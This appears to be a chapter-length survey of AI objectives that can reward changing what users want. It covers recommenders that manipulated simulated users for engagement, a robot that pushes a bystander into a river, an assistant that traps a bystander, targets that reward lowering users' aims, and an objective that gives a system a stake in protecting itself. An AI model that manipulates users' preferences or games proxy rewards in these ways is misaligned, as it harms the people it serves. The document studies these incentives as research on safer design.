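The best policy under final reward keeps Derek writing until the last step and then stops encouraging him. He gives up poetry, his old ambition returns, and he looks back on the unhappy years with approval.

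In a related example, which the paper describes as implausible, a man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for. Judged by his original wish, the best policy is to make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three. He then drinks two, so the system has satisfied his original wish by changing what he wants. This outcome scores 0 by his original preferences, up from −1, but −5 by his new ones, because he now wants three units and worries about dehydration.

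A more likely failure of initial reward is that it can keep people's preferences from changing, which Carroll and colleagues call lock-in. Suppose a therapy chatbot learns a user's preferences in the first week, when he approves of some unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that keeps serving those preferences will encourage the patterns, even if he was about to question them. In a version of the cooking game Overcooked, a player at first enjoys only delivering finished plates, but comes to enjoy any task he does. A robot partner that serves his initial tastes has a reason to stop him from carrying onions, even when carrying them would raise the score, because he might start to like it.

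Asking the user again every few months may not help. If the system has kept the user's preferences from changing, the user will report the same ones each time.

### The user as she would have become

Natural-shift reward tries to avoid lock-in by letting the judge change, but only in the ways she would have changed without the system:

*U* = the sum, over every step *t* and cognitive state θ, of *P*(θ at step *t* if the system does nothing) × *R*_θ(step *t*)

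If there is a 70% chance that a user would have taken up gardening by next spring anyway, the scores they would give as a gardener get 70% of the weight at that point.

This objective fails in Derek's case for the same reason initial reward does. Without the assistant he would never have become a poet, so he would have kept his ambition. It also fails in the case of the clickbait reader. Without the system's clickbait she would have stayed trusting, and a trusting reader scores clickbait at 3 and real news at 2. The system therefore shows her clickbait ten times and counts 30 points. In fact she scores the first item at 3, becomes disillusioned, and scores the other nine at 0.

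People can also change for the worse without the system's influence. If a user would have drifted into heavy gambling on his own, natural-shift reward gives the system an incentive to serve the preferences he would have had as a gambler.

The constrained objective uses real-time scores but allows only policies that leave the user's preferences developing exactly as they would have without the system's influence. This rules out Bob's conversion and Derek's misery, and the trusting reader gets real news. It would also rule out music teaching that changes a student's preferences. In most of the paper's examples, the only policy it allows is to do nothing.

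### A test on simulated users

Both objectives need an estimate of how someone would have developed in a life she didn't lead. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to make this estimate from ordinary records of what a recommender showed people and what they chose. They tested it on simulated users, whose true preferences they could look up.

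Their method trains a neural network to read a user's history and output probabilities for her current preferences. The network never sees the preferences themselves. A formula for how people choose turns its estimate into a prediction of what she will pick next, and training adjusts the network until the predictions match the choices on record. To forecast her preferences under a recommender that nobody has yet deployed, the researchers run a loop:

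1. The network estimates her preferences from her history so far.
2. The new recommender selects a set of items.
3. The choice formula picks one of them at random, giving more weight to items that suit her estimated preferences.
4. The program adds this choice to her history and returns to the first step.

Running the loop many times gives a range of possible futures. To estimate her natural preference shift, the researchers would ideally observe someone who could see and take in everything on offer. They instead use a recommender that shows random items, which at least does not select items strategically.

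They then change what the recommender earns for each item that a user chooses:

Reward = value to her as she is now + *ν*₁ × value to her as she first was + *ν*₂ × value to her as she would have become

*ν*₁ and *ν*₂ are weights, and the experiments weighted all three terms equally. The added terms penalize changing her, because an item that only the changed user likes scores low with the other two versions of her. Each figure in the table is a total for one simulated user, averaged over 1,000 runs.

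| Training | Judged by current preferences | Judged by initial preferences | Judged by natural-shift preferences | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Long-horizon training without a penalty clearly does best on engagement, which is shown in the first column and is what a company would normally look at. But the users' original selves would have found the items they ended up choosing worthless on average, and the people they would otherwise have become would have disliked those items. This recommender moved nearly everyone's preferences to the same place. Myopic training pushed users in the same direction, though less strongly.

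With the penalty, long-horizon training served all three versions of the user fairly well. The paper calls the loss of engagement slight, but it was 30%, which would matter to a company paid by engagement, and the penalised system scored below even the myopic system with no penalty. The rise in the last column is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers had trained the penalised systems to raise that sum, so the rise shows that the training worked. Whether the users were better off depends on whether their initial and natural preferences deserved the weight they got.

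Those systems learned by interacting directly with the simulated users. A real company would not want to use an untested recommender on its customers, so the researchers also trained systems entirely inside the learned model.

| Long-horizon system trained inside the model | True sum | Sum that the model predicted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No penalty | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| With penalty | 15.52 | 15.15 |

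The model ranked the two systems correctly. Its forecasts were accurate for the system that left people mostly alone but far too optimistic for the one that changed them. An auditor who relied on these forecasts would have chosen the right system but underestimated the harm of the other.

All this depends on the researchers' assumptions about users. Preferences in the simulation are directions on a circle, and an item is worth most to a user when its direction matches hers. Everyone starts near 130 degrees. Users' choices are partly random but favour items they value. The method is given the formula for these choices, although it still predicted preferences well when the researchers gave it a somewhat wrong one. Users also drift towards "convenient" preferences, which suit the items they expect to see. Choices are less random when a user's preferences are near either of two points on the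 circle, so a recommender can get more engagement from users there. The researchers chose this set-up so that a long-horizon system could gain from manipulating users, and they acknowledge that real settings may differ.

The natural baseline is also hard to define. Users with the random recommender drifted in the opposite direction from those with trained recommenders, because a random feed also shapes what people expect. People's tastes don't normally develop in front of a random feed. A chronological feed, a shelf of library books or a month offline would each produce a different "natural" user, and the choice among them changes how much influence the system appears to have.

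### Keeping the user's changes out of the reward

A penalty reduces what a system gains by changing a user. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a way to remove that gain altogether. It defines "delicate state" as any part of the world that is easy to manipulate and hard to write a good reward for, and its main example is a user's preferences. The method trains the system only on the effects of its actions that reach the reward without passing through the delicate state.

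To do this, the designer picks a default action and works out how the user's preferences would develop under it. The system's own action *a* then earns

*E*[*U* under *a*, with the user's preferences as they would be under the default]

The user in the earlier example clicks on 60% of political posts when political posts have worked her up, but would click on only 40% if calm. Suppose she clicks on 50% of apolitical posts. An ordinary system compares 60% with 50% and shows her politics. A path-specific system with apolitical posts as the default scores political posts as if she were still calm, so it compares 40% with 50% and leaves politics out. It has no incentive to work her up because its reward calculation excludes the effect of doing so on her clicks.

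The system can still respond to changes it didn't aim to cause. In a small test by Farquhar and colleagues, a robot is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. It gets 1 for taking the long route and 10 for the short one, but a person is standing on the short route, beside a river. An ordinary learner pushes the person into the river and takes the short route. The path-specific robot takes the long route, because its reward is calculated as if the person were still standing there. But if the person ends up in the river by accident, it takes the short route, even if it caused the accident itself.

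The default determines who judges the system. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three options: simulate how preferences would develop under some trusted policy, write down a rule for how they tend to develop, or hold them fixed. The third is the frozen user model that Everitt and colleagues proposed, so it goes out of date in the same way. The first two require a natural baseline, which again raises the problem of how to choose one.

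Removing a system's incentive to change users doesn't stop it from changing them. Farquhar and colleagues tried their method in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, where users grow more interested in whatever they see. All three versions slowed but didn't stop the drift in users' preferences, without noticeably reducing accuracy, and they added less than 15% to training time. Even a recommender that chose at random caused some drift, and a more accurate one caused more because it kept showing people the same topics.

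For this reason the method is safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. The paper compares a stable state to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. It suggests that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already live with pressure from many sides. The experiment on X gives reason to doubt this, because the platform's feed algorithm changed some users' political attitudes, perhaps only as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the posts that most interest someone, given what she already believes, may also radicalise her.

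The method is also hard to apply to real people. The designer needs a causal diagram of the user and some way of observing the user's beliefs and wants. Effects that unfold over several steps can't be measured by experiment alone, so estimating them takes a simulator or further assumptions. Somebody also has to decide which parts of a person are delicate. In the news simulation, the researchers protected users' interests but let the system build their loyalty, because they considered it fair to earn loyalty through good service. Given the evidence on habits, a critic might want to protect loyalty too.

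### An ideal version of the user

Designers could instead choose one version of the user as the judge and ignore the others. In Bob's case that seems easy, because most people would choose natural Bob. Economists and philosophers have long been drawn to a more general answer: the user as she would be if she were fully informed and thinking clearly. Sumner's requirement that satisfaction be informed and autonomous is similar.

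Nobody can consult an ideal observer. Carroll and colleagues note that one philosopher thought such an observer would have to know everything, and real users give their ratings while tired, hungry or misinformed. Designers therefore have to infer the ideal observer's verdict from imperfect ones, which requires a theory of which imperfections to correct.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) argues that such a theory can't come from the preferences themselves. Economists may exclude choices that people make under conditions such as addiction, and philosophers may "launder" preferences to remove biases. Either way, someone must decide which conditions to exclude or what counts as full information, and that requires a view about what is good for people. A woman who puts her career before her relationships may be ambitious or giving in to pressure, and her ranking of the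 two looks the same in both cases. If the paper is right, a privileged target is only partly subjective, because it still depends on the user's attitudes but the designers' values determine which attitudes count.

Even if the designers choose the right judge, the user may not stay like that judge. If they choose ambitious Derek, for example, the system turns him into unhappy Derek, just as it does under initial reward.

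### A veto for every version

ParetoUD avoids appointing a judge. It first keeps only policies that are unambiguously desirable, meaning that every version of the user the system could bring about scores them at least as highly as doing nothing:

*E*[*U* judged by θ, under the policy] ≥ *E*[*U* judged by θ, if the system does nothing], for every reachable θ

From these it selects a Pareto-efficient policy, one that can't be improved for any version of the person without making it worse for another. It may influence the person as long as no version objects. Suppose a woman wants to learn Spanish to talk to her in-laws, and lessons would also give her a love of Spanish novels. The system may teach her if both her current self and the self who loves novels prefer lessons to no lessons.

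Carroll and colleagues accept that such agreement may be rare. Natural Bob vetoes conspiracy theories, and tired Diana vetoes nudges. Converted Bob also has a veto, even if the system never creates him, because he is reachable: the system could create him. If he would score adding good science reporting to natural Bob's feed below doing nothing, ParetoUD forbids it. The more harm a system can do, the more peculiar people it could create, and the less good ParetoUD allows it to do. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no action passes, designers should ask whether to build the system at all.

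Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that doing nothing always passes the test, so ParetoUD would probably recommend it in most real situations. They also think that a system people talk to every day can't avoid influencing them, so the useful question is how much influence to allow.

### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran propose that a system should try to raise its best estimate of the user's well-being, but only by policies that stay within certain limits. Under one limit, reflective endorsement, the user looks back over the whole period at its end, and her dissatisfaction with it must be below a set tolerance. By itself, this limit has the same weakness as final reward, because converted Bob is delighted with his conversion.

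A second limit, which they call bounded influence, is meant to deal with that. It compares the user's expected preferences under the system with her expected preferences under some baseline, such as minimal intervention. Write Δ(*t*) for the distance between the two at step *t*. A policy is acceptable only if

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(*T*) ≤ *B*, and Δ(*t*) ≤ δ at every step

where *B* is the budget for the whole period and δ is a cap on each step. Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist would presumably exceed any sensible cap, whatever he said about it later. The two limits cover for each other to some extent, since a small change that a user comes to regret can pass the budget but fail reflective endorsement.

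The formulas need more work. Suppose a user's interest in politics, on a scale from 0 to 100, would have stayed at 20, and a system raises it to 25 in the first week and then leaves it there. The distance from the baseline is 5 every week, so a budget of 100 runs out after 20 weeks, although nothing has changed since the first. A lasting love of Bach would eventually exhaust the budget in the same way, while a brief fad would use little of it. The cap limits how far from the baseline the user can ever be, although Kanwal and Tran describe it as a limit on how fast preferences may shift. A cap of 10 would let a system move her 10 points overnight but not 11 points over ten years. To limit speed, a designer would have to cap the change in Δ from one step to the next.

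Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that the sizes of *B* and δ, the measure of distance and the baseline are all open questions. They suggest that the right baseline for an educational system might be a human tutor. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention works badly for someone whose existing path involves addiction or violence, because a system would use up its budget helping her leave that path. They propose a framework and report no experiments with it.

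Another of their limits may be more useful for distinguishing Bob from Diana. It requires that the system not increase the factual errors in the beliefs that shape a user's preferences. Promoting conspiracy theories breaks this rule, but a nudge to exercise need not. The rule succeeds where the eight objectives fail because it tests the user's beliefs against the facts, while the objectives depend only on her scores. However, it covers only factual matters on which there is reliable evidence.

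### When the user really has changed

Repairs that protect a user's earlier preferences carry the opposite risk, that the system may keep acting on preferences the user no longer has. Suppose a woman enjoys long philosophical discussions in which her AI assistant answers questions with questions. She then becomes a chief executive and wants direct answers, but never says so. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots detect such changes.

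The researchers generated six months of conversation for each of 360 simulated users. In these histories, life events change a user's preferences, and the user mentions the event without stating the new preference. A chatbot reads the history and must pick which of five replies would suit the user best. When a preference has changed, one of the wrong replies usually suits the old preference. They removed questions that other models could answer without reading the history, which left 4,245 questions.

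The best of 25 models chose correctly 52.8% of the time. On average, 29.2% of the models' mistakes were choices of the outdated preference, compared with the 25% expected if mistakes were spread evenly over the four wrong options. All 25 models showed this tendency, and all were less accurate about changed preferences than about unchanged ones, by an average of 2.7 percentage points. These differences are small, and the models also did badly on unchanged preferences, so many of their mistakes had other causes.

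To isolate the problem better, Li and colleagues ran a follow-up test on 200 questions, giving two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, only the relevant conversations. The models scored 27% and 58%, no better than with the full history. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change in preference raised accuracy by 22 and 11 points. Without that sentence, the models often failed to infer from a new job or a diagnosis that the person now wanted something different.

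To make the simulated changes realistic, Li and colleagues also followed 160 real people for 13 weeks. Participants named a planned experience, such as a new activity, and six of their preferences it might affect, then rated those preferences before and after the experience. After 17.5% of the events, two to five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of that movement may be noise or a change in how participants used the scale, but it suggests that people's preferences can change a good deal within a few weeks for reasons unrelated to a recommender or chatbot.

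This is a problem for natural-shift rewards, path-specific objectives and influence budgets, because each may need a forecast of how the user would have changed without the system. If a system misses the effect of her new job, it will attribute her new wants to its own influence and either pull her back towards the old ones or count the change against its influence budget. A model built for forecasting might do better than a general chatbot, but its task would be harder, because the chatbots only had to recognise a change that had already happened.

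The simplest remedy is to ask the user, since one sentence from her helped more than any of the memory tools Li and colleagues tried. Asking works well when the change came from her own life. But Bob, after his conversion, would also sincerely say that he wants something different now, so a system that accepts every such statement still allows the influence these repairs were meant to prevent.

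## Do objective-list targets remove the incentive?

Even a repaired subjective target scores a system by somebody's attitudes or responses. An objective-list target leaves out the user's opinion and might instead reward the system for her measured health or how much she has learned. The system then gains nothing by making her easier to please, but it can still gain by changing her in other ways, because people's wants and habits affect their health, what they learn and how many friends they have.

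### What goes on the list

In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Parfit (1984) gives a sample list of things that might be good for people whether or not they want them, but he doesn't defend it. John Finnis had already set out his own list in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980). *Defending the Objective List Theory of Well-Being* (Rice 2013) and *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being* (Fletcher 2013) are more recent defences.

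| Author | Good things | Pleasure or happiness? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finnis | Life (including health), knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, practical reasonableness, religion | No |
| Parfit | Moral goodness, rational activity, developing one's abilities, having children and being a good parent, knowledge, awareness of beauty | No |
| Rice | Loving relationships, meaningful knowledge, autonomy, achievement, pleasure | Yes |
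| Fletcher | Achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect, virtue | Yes |

Parfit's sample list also includes bad things, such as being deceived or manipulated. A desire theorist can agree that deception is bad for someone, but would say it is bad because she doesn't want it, whereas an objective-list theorist would say that its badness is why she doesn't want it. The difference matters when a system can change what people want. If a chatbot taught its users not to mind being lied to, a desire theorist might have to say that the lies had stopped harming them, while an objective-list theorist would say that the lies were as harmful as ever.

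The contented man with the companion chatbot has no more friends or knowledge than before, so his greater satisfaction does not count as a gain by itself on Finnis's list. He has gained on Fletcher's list, which includes pleasure, if his evenings are more pleasant. Fletcher argues that hedonism is an objective-list theory with one item, since a hedonist counts an ascetic's pleasure as good for him even though the ascetic is trying to avoid it. So a target that includes pleasure brings back part of the old incentive, because the system is rewarded for lowering people's expectations if that makes them feel better.

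Fletcher suggests deciding what belongs on the list by imagining two people who have the same goods, except that one has more of the item in question. If two men are equally healthy, content and accomplished, but only one has friends, anyone who thinks the one with friends is better off has some reason to put friendship on the list. Fletcher accepts that such judgments can mislead us. For example, we may be responding to how useful friends are.

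### Measured health as the target

Suppose a company rewards its system for users' measured health, using blood pressure, fitness tests and days in hospital. Lowering a user's expectations may still raise her satisfaction, but her satisfaction no longer affects the reward. In the causal diagrams introduced earlier, another path remains open:

recommendation → habits and desires → behaviour → measured health → reward

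The system can therefore still have an incentive to change what she wants and does, and may even have one to raise her expectations. Someone who thinks constant tiredness is normal won't see a doctor about it, so the system gains by making her dissatisfied with being tired. Similarly, once Nussbaum's malnourished women got clean water, the system would have gained from the programme that made them discontented.

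The figures in this example are invented. A system has a fixed amount of effort to spend on a woman who sits at a desk all day.

| How the system spends its effort | Her health | Her satisfaction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not at all | 5 | 6 |
| Lowering her expectations | 5 | 9 |
| Finding her a safe walking route to work | 6 | 7 |
| Giving her a taste for walking | 7 | 7 |
| Making her terrified of a heart attack | 8 | 3 |

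A system trained to raise a user's satisfaction might lower her expectations. Training it to improve her health instead could still give it an incentive to change her, for example by frightening her into healthier habits. Fear might not work so well in practice, since it can make people avoid doctors. But if two plans lead to the same health, a health target gives the system no reason to prefer the one that leaves her content.

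In *Personalized and Trust-Aware Health Recommendation Policies for a Construction Workplace*, Mollabagher, Gautam and colleagues (2026) simulated a system with an objective-list target. It advises building workers when to take a break, assuming wearable sensors track their health. Its reward contains no ratings. The system loses points when a worker's health declines and when he spends time on a break. The probability that he follows its advice equals his trust in it, on a scale from 0 to 1. If he takes the break, his health loss shrinks to 70% of what it was, and if he doesn't, it grows to 120%.

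A worker whose health is 20% below normal can take a break, which reduces the loss to 14%, or carry on, which raises it to 24%. With the weights in the simulation, the break lowers the health penalty at the next step by 0.05 points compared with carrying on, but loses working time worth 0.10 points. A system that looked only one step ahead would therefore score the break as the worse option. But an untreated loss keeps growing by a fifth at every step, so over a longer period the health benefit of the break outweighs the lost working time.

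Mollabagher and colleagues compared a planner that looks two steps ahead with a reinforcement learner trained over 30. The planner gave many types of worker no advice at first. For some types, this was because good advice would have increased their trust, and trusting workers take more breaks. Workers' trust in the planner and their health fell until it began advising them. The learner gave advice from the beginning. For one type of worker, this led to lower trust and worse health than under the planner early on, but eventually to higher trust and better health.

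The reward does not include trust. The learner builds trust because workers who trust it follow its advice, which improves their health. If the advice is good, most people would welcome that. But in the simulation, a worker's trust rises after advice only if he then feels unwell enough to think the advice was needed. Advice that keeps him well lowers his trust. A system could therefore gain by waiting until he felt ill before warning him, though the paper doesn't report that the learner did this. The researchers wrote the rule for trust themselves and haven't yet tested the system on real workers.

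### Five goods and how to measure them

Health is one of the easier goods to measure without asking people how they feel. The table compares it with four others.

| Good | Possible outside measures | What the person has to report | How changing her could raise the score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Health | Blood pressure, fitness, hospital stays | Pain, tiredness, low mood | New habits, or fear of illness |
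| Knowledge | Tests | Very little | Learning, or losing interest in anything the test leaves out |
| Friendship | Time with others, people who name her as a friend | Affection and trust | Becoming more sociable, or calling more people friends |
| Achievement | Finished projects, qualifications | What she was trying to do | Choosing easier aims |
| Autonomy | What she can do without the system | Whether she feels in charge | Feeling free while depending on the system |

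A health target that leaves out pain would miss much of what matters about health, and pain involves the patient's attitude. Parfit describes drugs after which people say that a sensation is the same but they no longer dislike it. We would call these effective painkillers, so a health target can't simply forbid changing a patient's attitude to a sensation. But once the target includes a symptom questionnaire, the system can also gain by shifting the standards patients use to report their symptoms.

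**Knowledge.** Learning changes people, so a knowledge target is supposed to reward changing the user, but it is difficult to reward the right changes. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests of whether chatbots support their users' agency, includes one on learning. A simulated student asks for guidance on a question, such as one about linear regression, but doesn't want the answer. The chatbot scores well if it gives useful help without giving the answer. This test measures the chatbot's behavior. Finding out whether a real student had learned anything would require testing her later without the chatbot.

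Somebody also has to decide which knowledge counts. Parfit discusses John Rawls's example of a man who wants to spend his life counting blades of grass on different lawns. He learns a new fact with every lawn. Rice's list refers to "meaningful" knowledge, which presumably excludes such facts, but a test can't measure meaningfulness until someone has defined it.

**Friendship.** A phone can record how much time a user spends with other people, but that may be a poor measure of friendship. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, a sycophantic chatbot lowered people's satisfaction with their social interactions but not the time they spent with others. Fletcher points out that friendship consists partly of positive attitudes, so asking people about those attitudes measures part of friendship itself. A stricter measure would count a friendship only when both people name each other. That would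 stop the man with the companion chatbot from raising his score by calling it his friend, unless the company let the chatbot name him as a friend too.

Fletcher describes achieving something as succeeding in one's aim. If a system earns reward for the share of aims its users achieve, it can raise the score by giving them easier aims. Suppose a woman has a 10% chance of finishing the novel she wants to write. The system persuades her to keep a diary instead, which she has a 95% chance of doing. Her expected score rises from 0.10 to 0.95, though she has become no better at writing. An objective-list target that includes achievement can therefore still reward a system for lowering users' expectations.

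Designers could give harder or worthier aims more points. If the novel is worth 100 points and the diary 2, her expected scores are 10 and 1.9, so the system gains nothing by talking her out of the novel. But it would gain by talking a contented diarist into writing a novel. Rawls's grass-counter could have done important work in applied mathematics, so the system would push him towards that, whether or not he wanted it. If users rated the difficulty themselves, the system could also gain by making easy tasks seem hard.

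A measure of autonomy that doesn't depend on a user's feelings has to be based on what she is able to do. Suppose a chatbot writes a woman's messages, plans her week and chooses her films, and she approves each suggestion. She may sincerely say that she runs her own life. A company that trained the chatbot on her answer could raise the score by adding more buttons for her to press, without giving her any more control. It would learn more about her autonomy by taking the chatbot away for a month and watching how she managed.

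### Rewarding a system for what people could do

Amartya Sen proposed that we judge how well off people are by their capabilities, meaning what they are really able to do and be. Someone who is fasting may eat as little as someone who is starving, but the person who is fasting could eat. Researchers in reinforcement learning have a related measure called empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defined in 2005. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, give the definition as

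Empowerment = max *I*(*A*; *S*)

Here *A* is a person's next *n* actions, *S* is the state of the world after them, and *I* is mutual information, which measures how much an observer would learn about *S* from knowing *A*. The maximum is over all the ways she could choose her actions, given the present situation.

A woman in a room with four doors, each leading somewhere different, has an empowerment of log₂ 4 = 2 bits, because her choice of door determines where she ends up. If someone locks two of the doors, her empowerment falls to 1 bit. If the doors lead to random places, it is 0, because her choice doesn't affect where she goes. None of these figures depends on what she wants or expects, so lowering her expectations doesn't change the score.

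*AvE* (2020) applied this idea to assistance. In its example, a person is trying to get down a hallway full of heavy objects, and an assistant can help by clearing the way without working out where she is going. This avoids many of the difficulties with subjective targets, because the assistant doesn't need to know her preferences or decide which version of her to believe.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) presents a version that works in more complicated settings. The researchers tested it in Overcooked, with a simulated human who prepared dishes while the assistant moved ingredients and plates. The table gives the average reward in three kitchens.

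| Assistant | Asymmetric kitchen | Ring-shaped kitchen | Cramped kitchen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New empowerment method | 72.0 | 8.4 | 91.3 |
| Inferring what the human wants | 60.3 | 6.0 | 39.2 |
| Earlier method (*AvE*) | 36.7 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Acting at random | 59.4 | 6.0 | 69.3 |

The new method did best in all three kitchens, while the earlier one did worse than random. In the ring-shaped kitchen, the assistant learned to wait for the human to put an onion in an empty pot and then add another, even though a second pot was nearly full. It followed the human's lead because that gave her actions more effect.

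The paper also proves that, under certain assumptions, high empowerment guarantees at least some average success over a long period, where the average covers every goal the person might have and treats them all as equally likely. A real person has particular goals, and achieving some of them reduces her options. The paper's example is a family that has a child and then has far fewer choices of holiday. An assistant that maximised a couple's empowerment might discourage them from having children, though having children is one of the goods on Parfit's sample list.

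There is another problem, which brings back the incentive to change the user. The new method doesn't use the maximum in Klyubin's definition. It uses "effective empowerment", which measures how much a person's actions affect the future given how she actually behaves:

Effective empowerment = *E*[Σ *γ*ᵗ *I*(her action at step *t*; a later state)]

where *γ* is a discount factor. Suppose the woman with four doors always goes through the first. Her choice is perfectly predictable, so it carries no information and her effective empowerment is 0. If she used all four equally often, it would be 2 bits. A system could raise this score by opening more doors, but it could also raise it by unsettling her habits. Someone devoted to a single craft might score below someone who can't stick to anything.

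The kitchen experiment doesn't show whether an assistant would do this to a person. The simulated cook followed a policy trained to imitate recorded play, so it had no wants or loyalties for the assistant to change.

Ellis and colleagues took the idea to a task that people do at work, which is writing computer code. They reasoned that a programmer has little influence while she types something predictable, so an assistant should type that part and stop when she has a real decision to make. They trained the assistant on the longest continuation of each program that a language model found sufficiently likely:

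*i** = the largest *i* for which −log *p*(next *i* pieces of text) < *η*

The threshold *η* sets how unlikely a continuation can become before the assistant stops. In a study with 18 programmers, 78% said they would enjoy using this assistant more than an ordinary one that could suggest up to 20 pieces of text at a time. They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the ordinary one's, and deleted less of what they had accepted.

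This is encouraging evidence that an assistant can learn when to stop without anyone rating it during training. But participants used each assistant for only 15 minutes, so the study can't show whether it left them more or less able to program alone. The training also used predictability as a rough substitute for measuring people's options.

### Power that runs through the assistant

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that empowerment in Klyubin's sense has no clear connection with being able to achieve goals. They draw on Sen to propose a measure that does. For each goal *g* that a person might have, they estimate *C*(*g*), the probability that she would reach it if she tried, with less credit for goals that take longer. Her power is then

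*I* = log₂ Σ *C*(*g*)²

They argue for an exponent above 1 on each probability, and suggest 2, so that reliable options count for more. If a person can reach two goals for certain, the formula gives log₂ 2 = 1. Four goals with a 50% chance each give log₂ (4 × 0.25) = 0, although the probabilities add up to 2 in both cases.

The system never tries to learn her actual goals. If she stops wanting friends, the sum still includes the goal of having friends, and her power falls only if she has become less able to make them. The system therefore can't raise her power in the way the companion chatbot raised its user's satisfaction.

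Heitzig and Potham's objective can still reward changing the user. *C*(*g*) depends on a model of how she behaves when she has a given goal, including her mistakes, so the system can raise it by making her more skilful or persistent. *C*(*g*) also depends on what the system itself will do. A woman who can manage very little alone, but whose assistant does whatever she asks, can reach thousands of goals, so she counts as powerful even though she is completely dependent. Her score includes her future power, so the system would have some reason to teach her to cope without it if it foresaw its own breakdown, but less if it expected to be there forever. Heitzig and Potham expect a system with their objective to protect itself from harm, which makes sense if its users' power depends on it.

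Their paper develops the theory and works through simple situations, leaving larger tests to a companion paper.

### More options for one person, fewer for another

A scheduling assistant can give a manager more choices by reserving every good meeting room, which leaves her colleagues with fewer. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) use this example in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* to introduce a problem they tested in a very simple simulation. On a grid of 25 squares, a user and a bystander walk towards their own goals while an assistant moves boxes that can block their way. The researchers trained one version of the assistant to increase the user's effective empowerment and another to help her reach the goal it inferred from her behaviour. The table shows how often, out of 100 layouts per row, the bystander ended up with less empowerment than under an assistant that acted at random.

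| What the assistant can do | Trained on the user's empowerment | Trained on the user's inferred goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistant had no objective that concerned the bystander. In one layout, it pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and stood on the goal for the rest of the session. In another, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left him there because freeing him didn't help the user.

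The empowerment assistant did no worse than the goal-inference assistant, and did much better when the assistants could freeze people. Yang and colleagues think this is because the empowerment calculation already assumed that the bystander would move at random, whereas the goal-inference assistant treated those movements as interference. Still, an assistant trained to give one person more options took options from another in at least a quarter of the layouts.

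The obvious remedy is to count both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues trained an assistant on the sum of the user's and the bystander's. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased his empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached fewer of her goals. The researchers chose to weight the two people equally, but they say there is no correct answer about whom to favour.

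Heitzig and Potham do take a position on this. They combine people's power by a formula that gives most weight to whoever has least:

*P* = −log₂ Σ 2^(−*ξI*)

where the sum is over people and *ξ* sets how strongly the formula favours the weak. With *ξ* = 1, two people with power 1 and 5 give a total of 0.91. One more unit for the stronger person raises it to 0.96, and one more for the weaker raises it to 1.83. A system with this objective would usually let the bystander out of the corner, provided its designers had remembered to include him.

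### Goods that leave a person cold

Suppose a system trained on an objective list raises every measure on it. A man who used to sit at home is now fit, well read and surrounded by people who like him, but he doesn't care about any of it. The philosopher Peter Railton argued that it would be "intolerably alienated" to think that something could be a person's good and yet fail to engage him. If Railton is right, the system hasn't improved the man's welfare.

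Fletcher agrees that some lists are open to this objection. A list that contained only certain kinds of work and social role would imply that people who loathed their work and role were doing well. But he replies that his own list avoids the objection because every good on it involves a favourable attitude. For example, a person can't have a friend without caring about him, or achieve something without having aimed at it.

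This seems a good defence of the theory, but it doesn't help much when the theory is used as a target. The goods that answer Railton's objection contain attitudes, so an accurate measure has to include those attitudes, and a system can then gain by changing them. Health is much easier to measure from outside, but it is not on Fletcher's list, and it is the kind of good a person can be indifferent to.

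Parfit ends his discussion by describing, but not adopting, a hybrid theory. On this view, it is good for someone to have knowledge, love or beauty in her life while strongly wanting them, but neither enjoyment nor an objective good has much value by itself. The table compares three targets for company, giving 1 point for success and 0 for failure.

| The user's situation | Gets what he wants | Has company | Hybrid |
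| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Has company and wants it | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Has company and doesn't want it | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Lacks company and wants it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lacks company and doesn't want it | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A lonely man starts in the third row of the table. A system trained to give him what he wants gets the same reward whether it finds him company or stops him wanting it. Under the objective-list and hybrid targets, it has to find him company. A man in the second row has people around him but doesn't enjoy their company. An objective-list target that counts company gives the system no reason to do more for him, while the hybrid target rewards it for getting him to enjoy the people around him. That would change him, but it may be just what a good friend would attempt.

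The hybrid therefore keeps an incentive to change what people want, but only towards wanting things on the list. It rules out the easiest manipulation, since changing the lonely man's desires won't raise the score while he remains alone. But measuring what he wants again means relying on his reports, so a system could gain by teaching him to say that he enjoys the company he has when he doesn't.

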